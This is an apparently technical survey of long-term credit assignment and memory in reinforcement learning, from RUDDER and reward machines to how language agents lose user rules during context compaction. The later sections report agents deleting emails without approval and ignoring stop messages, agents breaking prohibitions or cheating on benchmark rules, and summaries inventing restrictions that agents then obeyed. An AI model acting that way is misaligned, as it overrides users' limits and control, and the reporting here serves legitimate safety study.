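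$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\text{Var}\left[\sum_{\text{apples}} r\right] C + \text{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no apple phase}]},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the update from one episode and $C$ doesn't depend on the rewards. Once the apple rewards vary a lot, doubling their variance halves the ratio.

When apples were worth nothing, agents with a discount factor close to 1 solved the task despite the delay. When each apple was worth one point, an agent with $\gamma = 0.998$ learned more slowly. When each was worth five points, the total apple reward had a variance of 630, and every agent that relied on ordinary credit assignment failed.

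A variance of 630 is a standard deviation of about 25 points. If seeing the square raises the agent's chance of earning 10 points from 25% to 100%, it adds 7.5 points on average. Even if the agent already used the colour perfectly, it would need about 90 episodes with the square and 90 without it before the average difference reached twice its standard error.

### Paying the agent earlier

One remedy is to reward the agent when it picks up the key, which shortens the task's credit-assignment length. But it is hard to identify that moment automatically.

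RUDDER looks for changes in a prediction. A separate LSTM reads the episode and predicts its total return after every step, and the agent's new reward is the difference between successive predictions:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}.$$

Suppose half of the episodes so far included the key. The prediction starts at 0.5, rises to 1 when the agent picks up the key, and stays there, so the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for the pickup and nothing at step 500. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) points out that these changes in the prediction telescope, so they add up to the final prediction. RUDDER adds any remaining prediction error to the reward at the end, so the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode and the best policies stay the same. With a perfect predictor, no expected future reward is left, and the credit-assignment length drops from 500 to 1.

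But the predictor also needs a long memory, because it has to connect a return with an event hundreds of steps earlier. In their artificial tasks, Arjona-Medina and colleagues used an LSTM without a forget gate, so its cells never lose their content. They also fed the predictor the changes between successive steps so that it couldn't simply detect the key in the latest observation. If it could, picking up the key would receive no credit.

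In one task from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the outcome depends on the first two moves. The right pair loses 50 points at step 2 and earns 150 at step 20, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned far faster than Q-learning with $\lambda = 0.9$ and several other methods. Its Atari results are less impressive. A PPO agent with RUDDER had a higher final score than the PPO baseline in 29 of 52 games and a lower one in 23, which is hardly better than chance, although it did considerably better in four games chosen for their delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list very long sequences and spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations.

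RUDDER also can't discover a reward the agent has never earned. The version in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* starts training its predictor only after it has more than 256 episodes with at least two different returns. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) starts from a few demonstrations and can use an alignment model instead of the LSTM.

Hung and colleagues find the earlier moment through the agent's own memory. Their agent stores a representation of every step and looks up old ones by attention. When it makes a strong enough lookup at step $t'$, Temporal Value Transport (TVT) adds the value estimated just afterwards to the rewards of the steps it looked up:

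$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}.$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the attention on step $t$, and $\alpha$ was 0.9 in one of the tasks. Recent steps get nothing because ordinary updates can already reach them.

The agent with TVT solved Active Visual Match when apples were worth five points, and learned it faster than the ordinary agent did when they were worth nothing. It also solved a task that chained two such problems, in which it had to fetch a key to reach the coloured square. In another task, where touching an object reveals whether it will be valuable later, the agent usually touched all three objects with TVT and about one without it.

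The method works even in Key-to-Door, where the policy needs little memory. The value of standing at the door depends on whether the agent picked up the key, so the agent learns to look up the pickup in order to predict that value, and the lookup triggers credit for the pickup. This learning starts with the few episodes in which the agent picks up the key by chance.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced the lookup with a regression. A network tries to explain each reward by the current state and a sum of contributions from all earlier states:

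$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t) \sum_{k<t} c(s_k).$$

The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states count toward the current reward. If opening the door gives 5 points only in episodes where the agent has the key, the network can learn a contribution $c$ of about 5 for the state in which the agent picks up the key. The agent then receives $c(s_t)$, its "synthetic return", as extra reward as soon as it enters that state. Training the network requires a buffer of past states, but the agent's policy doesn't have to look anything up.

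In a version of the game Catch that withholds all points until the end of 20 rounds, the agent with synthetic returns caught every ball, while the same agent without them averaged 13. It did so with a discount factor of 0.90, which suggests that the credit-assignment length had become short. In the Atari game Skiing, which penalises missed gates only at the end, it reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best agent. These figures come from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report large differences between runs.

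The regression doesn't determine how to divide credit among several states that predict the same reward. For example, if the key stays visible, every later state predicts the reward as well as the pickup does. Synthetic returns can also count a reward twice. If opening the door earns 5 points, then with equal weights and no discount, picking up the key would be worth 10 points to the agent, 5 from the network and 5 from the door. An agent offered 7 points to leave the key alone would wrongly refuse.

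### Taking luck out of the return

Counterfactual credit assignment removes noise from the comparison between actions without changing when rewards arrive. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when the return that followed it exceeded a baseline, usually the expected return at that point. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a new football player who plays badly but wins because of a strong teammate. An ordinary baseline is based on an average teammate, so the victory makes all the player's bad moves more likely. A baseline that included the teammate's skill, learned in hindsight, would be close to the actual return, so the bad moves would get almost no reinforcement.

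The advantage of an action then becomes

$$G_t - V(X_t, \Phi_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the history and $\Phi_t$ summarises what happened later. If $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action given the history, the policy gradient is still correct on average and the variance of the advantage is no higher than before. In Key-to-Door, $\Phi_t$ could include how many apples happened to be in the room. It must not include whether the door opened, because the baseline would then absorb the very reward that the key deserves credit for.

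*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that removing luck from credit assignment helps when there is noise but gains little when delay is the only problem. In its 100-step task, the first action selects a branch where either skill or luck determines the final reward. Without added noise, several standard methods did as well as the paper's new counterfactual method or better. With noise of standard deviation 3, the counterfactual method beat them all.

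| Method | Credit-assignment length of the task | Best policy | How it finds the earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-step and lambda returns | unchanged | unchanged | by position in time |
| RUDDER | as low as 1 | unchanged | the memory of a separate predictor |
| Temporal Value Transport | shorter | can change | the agent's own memory lookups |
| Synthetic returns | shorter | can change | a regression on stored states |
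| Counterfactual credit | unchanged | unchanged | no search; it filters the noise from later events |

### Credit for an observation

To credit the trip to a cue even before the agent has learned to use the cue, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, propose to measure what an observation would be worth to an agent that used it well. Their measure is the value of information, which for a single cue and a single decision comes to

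$$\Lambda = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(H_{\text{with cue}}, a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(H_{\text{without cue}}, a)\right].$$

Both averages condition on what the agent knew before it went for the cue. At the junction of a T-maze, the agent can expect a reward of 1 with the cue and 0.5 without it, so the cue is worth 0.5. The agent would estimate both averages from the same recorded episodes, masking the cue when estimating the second. It would also learn the action values from all past episodes, so even a few chance encounters with the cue would keep contributing to learning.

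Strauss and colleagues discount this value and add it to what the agent could earn without the observation. They prove that the sum is a lower bound on the value of the action that obtained the observation. The agent would raise its temporal-difference target to this bound whenever the ordinary target is lower. In the Active T-Maze, a single update could then connect the junction with the first step. The rewards stay the same, so this would speed up learning without shortening the task's credit-assignment length. If the quantities are exact, the target can't exceed the true value, which is an advantage over synthetic returns.

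However, the bound assumes that the agent follows its exploring policy until the decision. In the Active T-Maze, one wrong step after reading the cue loses the goal, so the bound would be very low for an agent that explores a lot. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates would also bias the target upwards.

Strauss and colleagues have not yet implemented or tested the estimate of information value or the new target. They report results only for a way to search a stored memory, trained with ordinary PPO. In MiniGrid-Memory with a context of five tokens, an agent that could search reached a return of 0.95 after 0.59 million steps, compared with 1.38 million for an agent that couldn't. The agent without search solved the task even though it shouldn't have been able to remember the cue. It encoded the cue in its own behaviour, either by waiting a different number of steps for each cue or by turning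 back and forth in a pattern that depended on the cue.

### Credit for what a language agent writes

Many language agents keep their memory as text, and each rewrite may affect the reward only much later. *Learning What to Remember* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write notes of at most 256 tokens (word fragments) as it processes a scientific paper in 1,024-token passages. A second, frozen model uses the notes to extract facts from each passage.

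Good notes don't prove that the latest rewrite was good, since most of the content may have been there before. The paper therefore lets the frozen model work with the old notes and the new ones. If $F_{t,j}$ is how useful the notes after rewrite $t$ are for passage $j$, the gain from that rewrite is

$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right).$$

Suppose the old notes score 0.6 on both the current passage and the next, while the new notes score 0.5 and 0.9. The new notes total 1.4, but the old ones would already have scored 1.2, so the gain is 0.2. A rule based only on the current passage would have penalised this rewrite.

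These gains give credit for future usefulness immediately, which shortens the credit-assignment length without changing the best policy (a case of potential-based shaping). But training sums all gains to the end of the document, and that sum equals the ordinary return minus the usefulness of the old notes. The method therefore acts in practice as a better baseline, much like counterfactual credit. On an untrained writer, it reduced gradient variance by 25% (95% confidence interval 6% to 43%).

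The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Notes | Average length in tokens | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Untrained writer | 202 | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| Trained on gains, compared within groups of eight | 72 | 45.5 | 20.1 |
| Trained on gains, compared with past averages | 43 | 51.3 | 26.5 |

Other reward rules, based on the final score alone, the ordinary return, or each rewrite's effect on the current passage alone, did not consistently beat having no notes. The ordinary return is the most informative comparison because it has the same expected gradient as the method's own reward, so its failure is evidence that noise was the obstacle. Still, the last two rows differ only in how training compares the gains, and that difference accounted for about six points. The method also needs labelled facts for the individual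 passages, which many tasks with a truly delayed reward lack.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem with written memory. Many language models learn by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. Once the attempts have written different things, their later sessions start from different memories, so a good edit may look bad because of an earlier mistake. Memory-R2 saves the memory before some of the sessions, repeats each of those sessions several times from the saved state, and compares the results on questions about that session. It also still compares complete attempts, because the repeats can't show whether a fact survives later edits.

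On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the ablations separate the effects:

| Training | F1 | Required evidence missing from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Without the repeated sessions | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| Without gradually longer conversations | 24.1 | 46.5% |

Yan and colleagues gained more than 25 points by training the agent on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, compared with three points from a new rule that assigned credit more fairly. When they trained directly on 32 sessions, F1 on the validation set peaked at 47 and then fell to 27, as early errors in the memory spread to later sessions. Starting with fewer sessions kept the delay before the reward short until the agent could edit the memory reliably.

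Rewrites can also be graded without extra attempts if the relevant parts of each passage are annotated. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same model only those parts and measures the probability it assigns to the notes that the agent wrote from the full passage. The score is set to 0 if the final answer is wrong. But this method rewards notes for resembling what the model would write from the relevant parts, whether or not they turn out to be useful, so it can change which policy is best.

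### How much of the 2023 finding is left?

The strongest support for the finding predates 2023. Hung and colleagues tested the same memory agent on passive and active versions of Visual Match. The agent solved the passive version even with a discount factor of 0.96, which makes rewards more than a few dozen steps away almost irrelevant. It failed the active version with five-point apples, but succeeded when only the credit rule was changed. This comparison is cleaner than Ni and colleagues' argument by elimination because the memory stayed the same throughout. It also extends the finding to an agent that learns by policy gradient, whereas Ni and colleagues used methods based on Q-values.

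The distance over which an agent can assign credit depends on the discount and the noise from other rewards as well as on the number of steps, so the failure at 250 steps isn't a fixed limit for ordinary learning. In the Key-to-Door experiments by Hung and colleagues, even an LSTM agent without TVT learned to fetch the key when it used no discount and the apple rewards varied little. Its performance fell steadily as the apple rewards varied more.

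The finding also holds only when the learning rule doesn't use the memory. TVT can credit an old step only if the agent can retrieve that step from memory, which a plain LSTM can't do. RUDDER can credit an old action only if its predictor retains information about it. With either method, a better sequence model could well improve long-term credit assignment. Stable Hadamard Memory's success in Key-to-Door suggests that a better model sometimes helps even with ordinary temporal-difference updates.

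It is still unknown whether these methods can solve the Active T-Maze. TVT and synthetic returns are older than the maze and were tested on other tasks. Strauss and colleagues cite the transformer's failure to fetch a cue as a motivation for their method, but they haven't yet tested it on a task that requires fetching one.

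## Why does learned memory fail when a safety-relevant event lies far in the past?

Forgetting a warning can do more damage than forgetting the cue in a T-maze, which only loses the agent a point. Suppose an agent runs a machine for 500 steps. In some episodes, a red light comes on at step 3 only, to warn that a certain valve must stay shut. The agent can't reach the valve until step 500. Opening it then earns 1 point in an ordinary episode but loses 10 points after a warning. Leaving it shut earns nothing.

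Under Ni and colleagues' definitions, the memory length is 498 because the decision at step 500 depends on what the agent saw at step 3. The credit-assignment length is 1 because the penalty follows immediately.

Now suppose the warning is a note that the agent has to choose to open at step 3. Opening it doesn't affect the reward until step 500, so the credit-assignment length is also 498. (The agent sees the text at step 4, so the memory length is strictly 497.) The two versions of the warning correspond to the passive and active T-mazes, but with higher stakes.

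### Finding the cause

If the agent opens the valve despite an earlier warning, a quick check is to show the warning again at step 499. An agent that still opens the valve has a problem other than memory. It may not have learned what the warning means, or its training may have given the penalty too little weight. If the reminder works, the original failure has several possible causes, each of which needs a different test.

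**The warning has left the context window.** With a window of 400 steps, the red light is outside the window from step 403 onwards. Running a recorded episode through the network twice, once as recorded and once with the light erased, tests whether any information about the light still reaches the decision. If the action probabilities at step 500 are exactly equal, none does. The failure should disappear abruptly as the warning is moved closer to the decision.

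**No gradient reached the step that should have stored the event.** With a truncation length of 50, for example, the error at step 500 can't train the network to store a warning that appeared at step 3. The best test is to retrain with a longer truncation length and change nothing else. It also helps to train a separate classifier to detect the warning from the hidden state. If the classifier fails at step 4, the network never stored the warning. Success at step 4 proves little, since a network may hold a recent observation for a few steps without having learned to.

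**Later observations overwrote the warning.** Here the classifier succeeds at step 4 but fails at, say, step 300. If the warning survives when the observations in between are replaced with blanks, something in those observations erased it. Otherwise, it faded by itself.

**Training episodes were shorter than deployment.** An agent trained on 100-step episodes has never had to remember a warning for 498 steps. If tested with gaps of 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps, it should do well up to about the training length and worse after that. This failure can resemble a window limit, but it starts near the training length rather than the window length. It can also occur when the agent still has access to every observation, as it did for the full-history agent in the 4,000-step maze.

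**The agent never learned to open the note.** This applies only to the version with the note. To test for it, researchers can count how often the agent opens the note, then run episodes in which the note opens automatically. If the agent obeys the note when shown it but seldom opens it, the problem is credit assignment or exploration, and a better memory won't solve it.

More than one cause can be present. An agent trained with a 50-step truncation length on 100-step episodes would probably still fail if its designers fixed only one of these limits.

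### One warning in a thousand episodes

In a T-maze, the agent sees a cue in every episode, but serious warnings are usually rare. If the red light comes on in 1 of 1,000 episodes, an agent trained for 100,000 episodes sees it in about 100 of them.

An agent that obeys every warning averages 0.999 points per episode. An agent that ignores every warning averages

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-10) = 0.989.$$

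Ignoring the penalty of 10 therefore lowers average return by 0.01, and the unsafe agent still gets 99% of the best possible score. If other rewards in the episode vary with a standard deviation of one point, it would take more than 80,000 test episodes with each agent for the gap in average return to reach twice its standard error. A test of 1,000 ordinary episodes has a 37% chance of containing no warning. Testing on episodes that deliberately include the warning is much more efficient. If an agent commits no violations in 100 such episodes, its true violation rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

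Rarity makes learning harder as well as testing. Before the network has learned to retain the warning in memory, warned and ordinary episodes look the same at step 500, and opening the valve is worth 0.989 on average. The agent therefore learns to open it, and the occasional penalty appears random. An agent without memory would do better by leaving the valve shut only if the penalty exceeded 999 points, and it would then leave the valve shut in every episode.

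A faint memory isn't enough either. In a T-maze with two equally likely cues, the slightest trace of the right one is worth acting on. Here, if $p$ is the probability that there was a warning, given what the agent remembers, leaving the valve shut is better only when

$$(1 - p) - 10p < 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

The starting probability of a warning is 1 in 1,000, so the memory trace has to be about 100 times as likely after a warning as without one. A network whose memory is good enough for the T-maze could easily fall short of that ratio.

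Opening the note is also worth at most 0.01 points per episode. If opening it loses more points than that, for instance because it takes time, the best policy under this reward is never to read warnings. With a discount factor of 0.99, the benefit discounted to step 3 is about 0.00007.

Designers can show the warning more often in training, but this changes what the agent should do when it isn't sure whether there was a warning. If half of the training episodes contain a warning, an agent with no memory loses 4.5 points on average by opening the valve, so it never does. It would pass any test made up only of episodes with a warning, so the test also needs episodes without one, in which the agent should open the valve.

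### Reinforcement learning with rules about the past

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) provides some direct evidence on how agents with learned memory handle safety rules that depend on recent history. In one simulated task, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. In another, a ball or a car could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone.

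The agents weren't given the rules, so for each task a GRU learned to tell safe from unsafe behaviour using about 400,000 labelled recordings. The policy received the GRU's hidden state as a summary of the history. This policy did better than one without the summary in three tasks, but the policy without it still did decently in almost all of them. Low and Kumar suggest that the policy without the summary could use the current state as a clue to the past. A robot moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while, but the current state holds no such clue about the red light.

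An agent trained without the safety rules earned more reward than the safe agent and quickly settled on unsafe behaviour. Another agent had the same memory as the safe one but adjusted the balance between reward and safety differently. In every task, it fell short of the target of 90% safe episodes, so access to the relevant history doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) used episodes of up to 500 steps in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. In five simulated control tasks, a position, such as that of a cart or a robot's fingertip, had to go above 3, later go below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. In a harder version, the position also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to either side.

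Bozkurt and colleagues trained an LSTM agent and three agents that saw the last 5, 50 or 500 positions. All of them did much worse once the deadline applied. Agents with an explicit record of their progress through the rule learned well with and without the deadline. The agent with 500 positions could see the whole episode, so missing information can't explain why it did worse.

The agents with the explicit record also received a different reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The part of the rule that Bozkurt and colleagues label "safety", staying between −6 and 6, requires no memory. Training lasted 400,000 steps, the equivalent of 800 full episodes. If warnings occurred once per thousand episodes on average, an agent would have a 45% chance of never seeing one during training.

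Neither experiment varied how long ago the relevant event happened, so any limit at a particular distance has to be inferred from mazes. The T-maze results of Ni and colleagues suggest that a transformer with the whole episode in its window could remember the red light for 498 steps, that an LSTM probably couldn't, and that both would probably fail with the note. But the agents in those mazes saw or could fetch a cue in every episode, and the two cues were equally common. The rarity of warnings suggests that the mazes make the problem look easier than it is, although a penalty of 10 also gives each warned episode more influence on training.

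### Instructions lost in a summary

Language agents allow a more direct test, because a user can state a rule and then see whether the agent breaks it. When a session gets too long for the context window, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarizes the session and the agent continues from that summary instead of the full history.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began removing hundreds of emails. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post reproduced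 on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent three messages within three minutes telling it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the user's rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%).

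The "continue" message complicates the before-and-after comparison because an agent might take it as permission. In Wang and colleagues' reminder test, restating the rule straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with violations from 30 to 13, so forgetting was a large part of the problem but not all of it. In at least one session, the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting emails, and a reminder would have to override that description.

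Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks with rules such as "never email anyone outside the company". No model broke a rule that was in its full context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. When they were given no rule, they took the forbidden actions in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed much of the rules' effect. In a set of 81 compacted episodes, there were no violations in the 18 where the rule survived, but there were violations in 40% of the 63 where it was lost.

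Chen then edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back. It also never broke the rule in a long context without compaction, so length alone wasn't the cause there. The same model broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Which model wrote the memory mattered more than which model acted on it.

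### A rule can fail while it is still in view

A longer window doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately varied the length of the history and whether the user restated an old safety rule when returning to a task. The longer histories had only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule, over five runs of 103 scenarios.

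| | Rule restated | Rule only in the earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

This design is close to the one needed to test the delayed-warning example. A long history and an unrepeated rule caused failures only in combination. In 11.5% of the matched cases, the agent was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. Because the experiment tested only two history lengths, it can't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly.

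Shen and colleagues also show how small risks add up. If the chance of a violation is at least $\epsilon$ at every opportunity, then the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

A 1% risk of a violation at each opportunity adds up to a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 opportunities. A test of a single decision would therefore understate the danger if the valve stayed within reach after step 500.

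Prohibitions may be especially fragile. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents increasingly break "do not" rules as a conversation goes on but keep following "do" rules. An agent that must include something in every reply can copy its earlier replies, but it has no such example to copy when it must leave something out. The paper attributes most of the decline to the old rule competing with newer text for attention, though its design can't fully separate the two explanations.

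### High scores with missing rules

The best example of a score that hides the problem comes from coding agents. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied the token count at which compaction started, from 160,000 to 380,000. This made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with windows of about a million tokens that compacted regularly.

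In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarizer had been explicitly asked to include constraints. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules were only in the conversation, so a rule left out of one summary could not be recovered in later ones.

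Salle and colleagues also found that, in 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. A summary written to help the agent finish the task can omit a prohibition without making the task harder.

A missing rule doesn't prove that the agent broke it. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues point out that the violation could instead cause the omission, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

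### What carries over from the valve to language agents

Neither kind of agent can act on information that its memory has lost, but a language model also has habits from training. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. A model can still follow a general norm from training after the summary has lost it, but it can't recover from its weights the fact that a particular valve has to stay shut today.

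Language agents also lose old information through overwriting, but the loss depends on how often the summary is rewritten and how much it has to compress, so a count of 498 steps has no direct equivalent for them. Violations in Chen's tests rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. When Chen cut the summary's length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of users' rules in one set of 10,000-token agent sessions and far fewer at 100,000 tokens, although the summaries stayed about the same length.

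Yue's case closely parallels the gap between training and deployment, because the small inbox never triggered the part of the system that failed.

Truncated gradients are a poor explanation for these failures, because the user states the rule during the session and the agent needs it before any training on that session takes place. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction of what will be needed later in the session. A recurrent network has a similar problem at step 3, when it must select what to store before later events show what matters.

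Credit assignment matters when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own summaries, as Cursor does with its coding model. Leaving a rule out of a summary lowers the reward only if the rule matters later in the same task and the grader checks it. If that is rare, training does little to teach the model to keep the rule, just as 100 warnings in 100,000 episodes do little to teach a policy to remember the red light.

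Memory can also fail by producing a warning that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes agents whose summaries turned an earlier rejection into a general requirement to ask for approval. It also cites a case from OpenAI's training runs in which an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. OpenAI flagged self-written instructions in 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's. Not all of these would be false warnings, but even the lower rate exceeds one in a thousand. If an agent's memory invented warnings that often, most of the warnings it remembered would be false.

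## What does an explicit memory state solve, and what does it leave unsolved?

If designers know in advance that a red light will matter, they can write a small program that sets a flag when the light comes on and includes the flag in the policy's input at every later step, instead of relying on training to discover that the light matters. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to do this.

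A reward machine is a finite automaton, which means a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. It runs alongside the task. After each step, a detector reports which of a short list of named events have just happened, and the machine updates its state:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta\big(u_t,\; L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $s$ is the situation in the environment, $u$ is the machine's state, $L$ is the detector and $\delta$ is the machine's rulebook. The machine also sets the reward. In one example, a robot has to pick up coffee and take it to an office. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and switches to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee maker. The robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the office in the "has coffee" state and nothing for arriving in the "no coffee yet" state.

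The robot's position therefore determines the reward only when combined with the machine's state. The policy receives both, and any standard learning algorithm can treat each pair $(s, u)$ as one situation. The set of these pairs is the product of the task and the automaton.

### One flag instead of 498 steps

Suppose the agent in the delayed-warning task can see everything that matters except whether the red light came on earlier. The machine needs only a flag $u$, which is 0 until the light comes on and 1 from then on. At the valve, the reward is

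$$r_{500} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{open, } u = 0 \\ -10 & \text{open, } u = 1 \\ 0 & \text{shut.} \end{cases}$$

Older history adds nothing to this, so the reward memory length is 1. The transition memory length is also 1, because $s_t$ and the action predict the next situation, and the rulebook then determines the next flag. By the theorem of Ni and colleagues, the best policy needs a memory length of at most 1, down from 498. This bound would be the same if the light had come on a million steps earlier. The task still requires memory, but the rulebook now keeps the warning in the flag, so no gradient has to reach step 3 and the warning can't fade or leave a context window.

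A reward machine can also make up for the rarity of warnings. Since the training program knows the rules, it can work out after every real step what the reward would have been in each of the machine's other states. Toro Icarte and colleagues feed these counterfactual experiences to the agent along with the real one. Each ordinary episode in which the agent opens the valve then also provides an example of opening it after a warning and losing 10 points. In 100,000 episodes, the agent could get nearly 100,000 such examples instead of about 100. (This relies on the light changing nothing else in the environment.)

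In tests, the method trained a simulated robot to run back and forth between two points, completing nine laps per episode. The same learning algorithm without counterfactual experiences was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

### The note still has to be read

If the warning is a note, the flag has to track what the agent has read, so it needs three values: unread, read with no warning, and read with a warning. A flag connected to the warning itself would tell the agent about the valve even if it hadn't opened the note, which would be a different task. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that showing an agent the true events can change the best behaviour in a partially observed task, but not in a fully observed one.

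With the three-valued flag, the best policy again needs a memory length of 1. But opening the note still doesn't affect any reward until step 500, so the credit-assignment length stays at 498. The flag makes the note similar to Bob's key, which is always visible but brings no benefit for a long time.

### Rewarding the reading at once

Potential-based reward shaping can bring the benefit forward. The designer gives each machine state a number $\Phi(u)$, its potential, and adds to every reward

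$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t).$$

Suppose there is no discount, the unread state has potential 0, and both read states have potential 0.01, which is what reading is worth. The potential returns to 0 when the episode ends.

| | Step 3 | Steps 4 to 499 | Step 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads: expected task reward | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Agent reads: shaping | +0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
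| Agent doesn't read: expected task reward | 0 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Agent doesn't read: shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the shaping bonus, reading earns more reward after one step, so the credit-assignment length at step 3 falls from 498 to 1. The last step subtracts the bonus, so each total is the same as it was without shaping.

This works for any potential because the terms in between cancel. Over $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

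$$\gamma^N \Phi(u_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(u_{\text{start}}).$$

If the final potential is zero, the agent's actions can't affect this sum, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved the original result in 1999 for potentials that depend on the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to potentials that depend on the history, as a machine's state does.

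The guarantee holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the agent's objective. For tasks with episodes that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero, but allows the potentials to change during training. Toro Icarte and colleagues require only that all terminal potentials be equal. That is enough if every episode lasts 500 steps, but if episode lengths vary and rewards are discounted, the agent could gain by ending episodes earlier or later. For tasks that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a discount and a bounded potential.

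None of this guarantees faster learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed depends on the potential. In the coffee example, Toro Icarte and colleagues set each potential to minus the machine state's value, which gives −0.9 before the coffee and −1 after it with $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot then earns 0.09 for each step without coffee, 0 for picking it up, and 0.9 for ending the episode by stepping on a decoration. With the opposite sign, these rewards would be −0.09, 0 and −0.9, which penalize delay and stepping on decorations from the start. Both versions have the same best policy. In the experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds but didn't help in continuous tasks.

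Shaping also doesn't make reading more worthwhile. It lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, so the gap between reading and not reading stays at 0.01. If the penalty for opening the note is larger than that, the best policy still leaves it unopened. A designer who wants the agent to read every warning has to change the task's reward, for instance by letting the agent keep the bonus.

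### Learned machines against LSTMs

A program can also learn the machine from experience. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) proves that a suitable machine exists for any partially observable task in which the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The current observation and the machine's state then predict the next observation and reward as accurately as the full history does.

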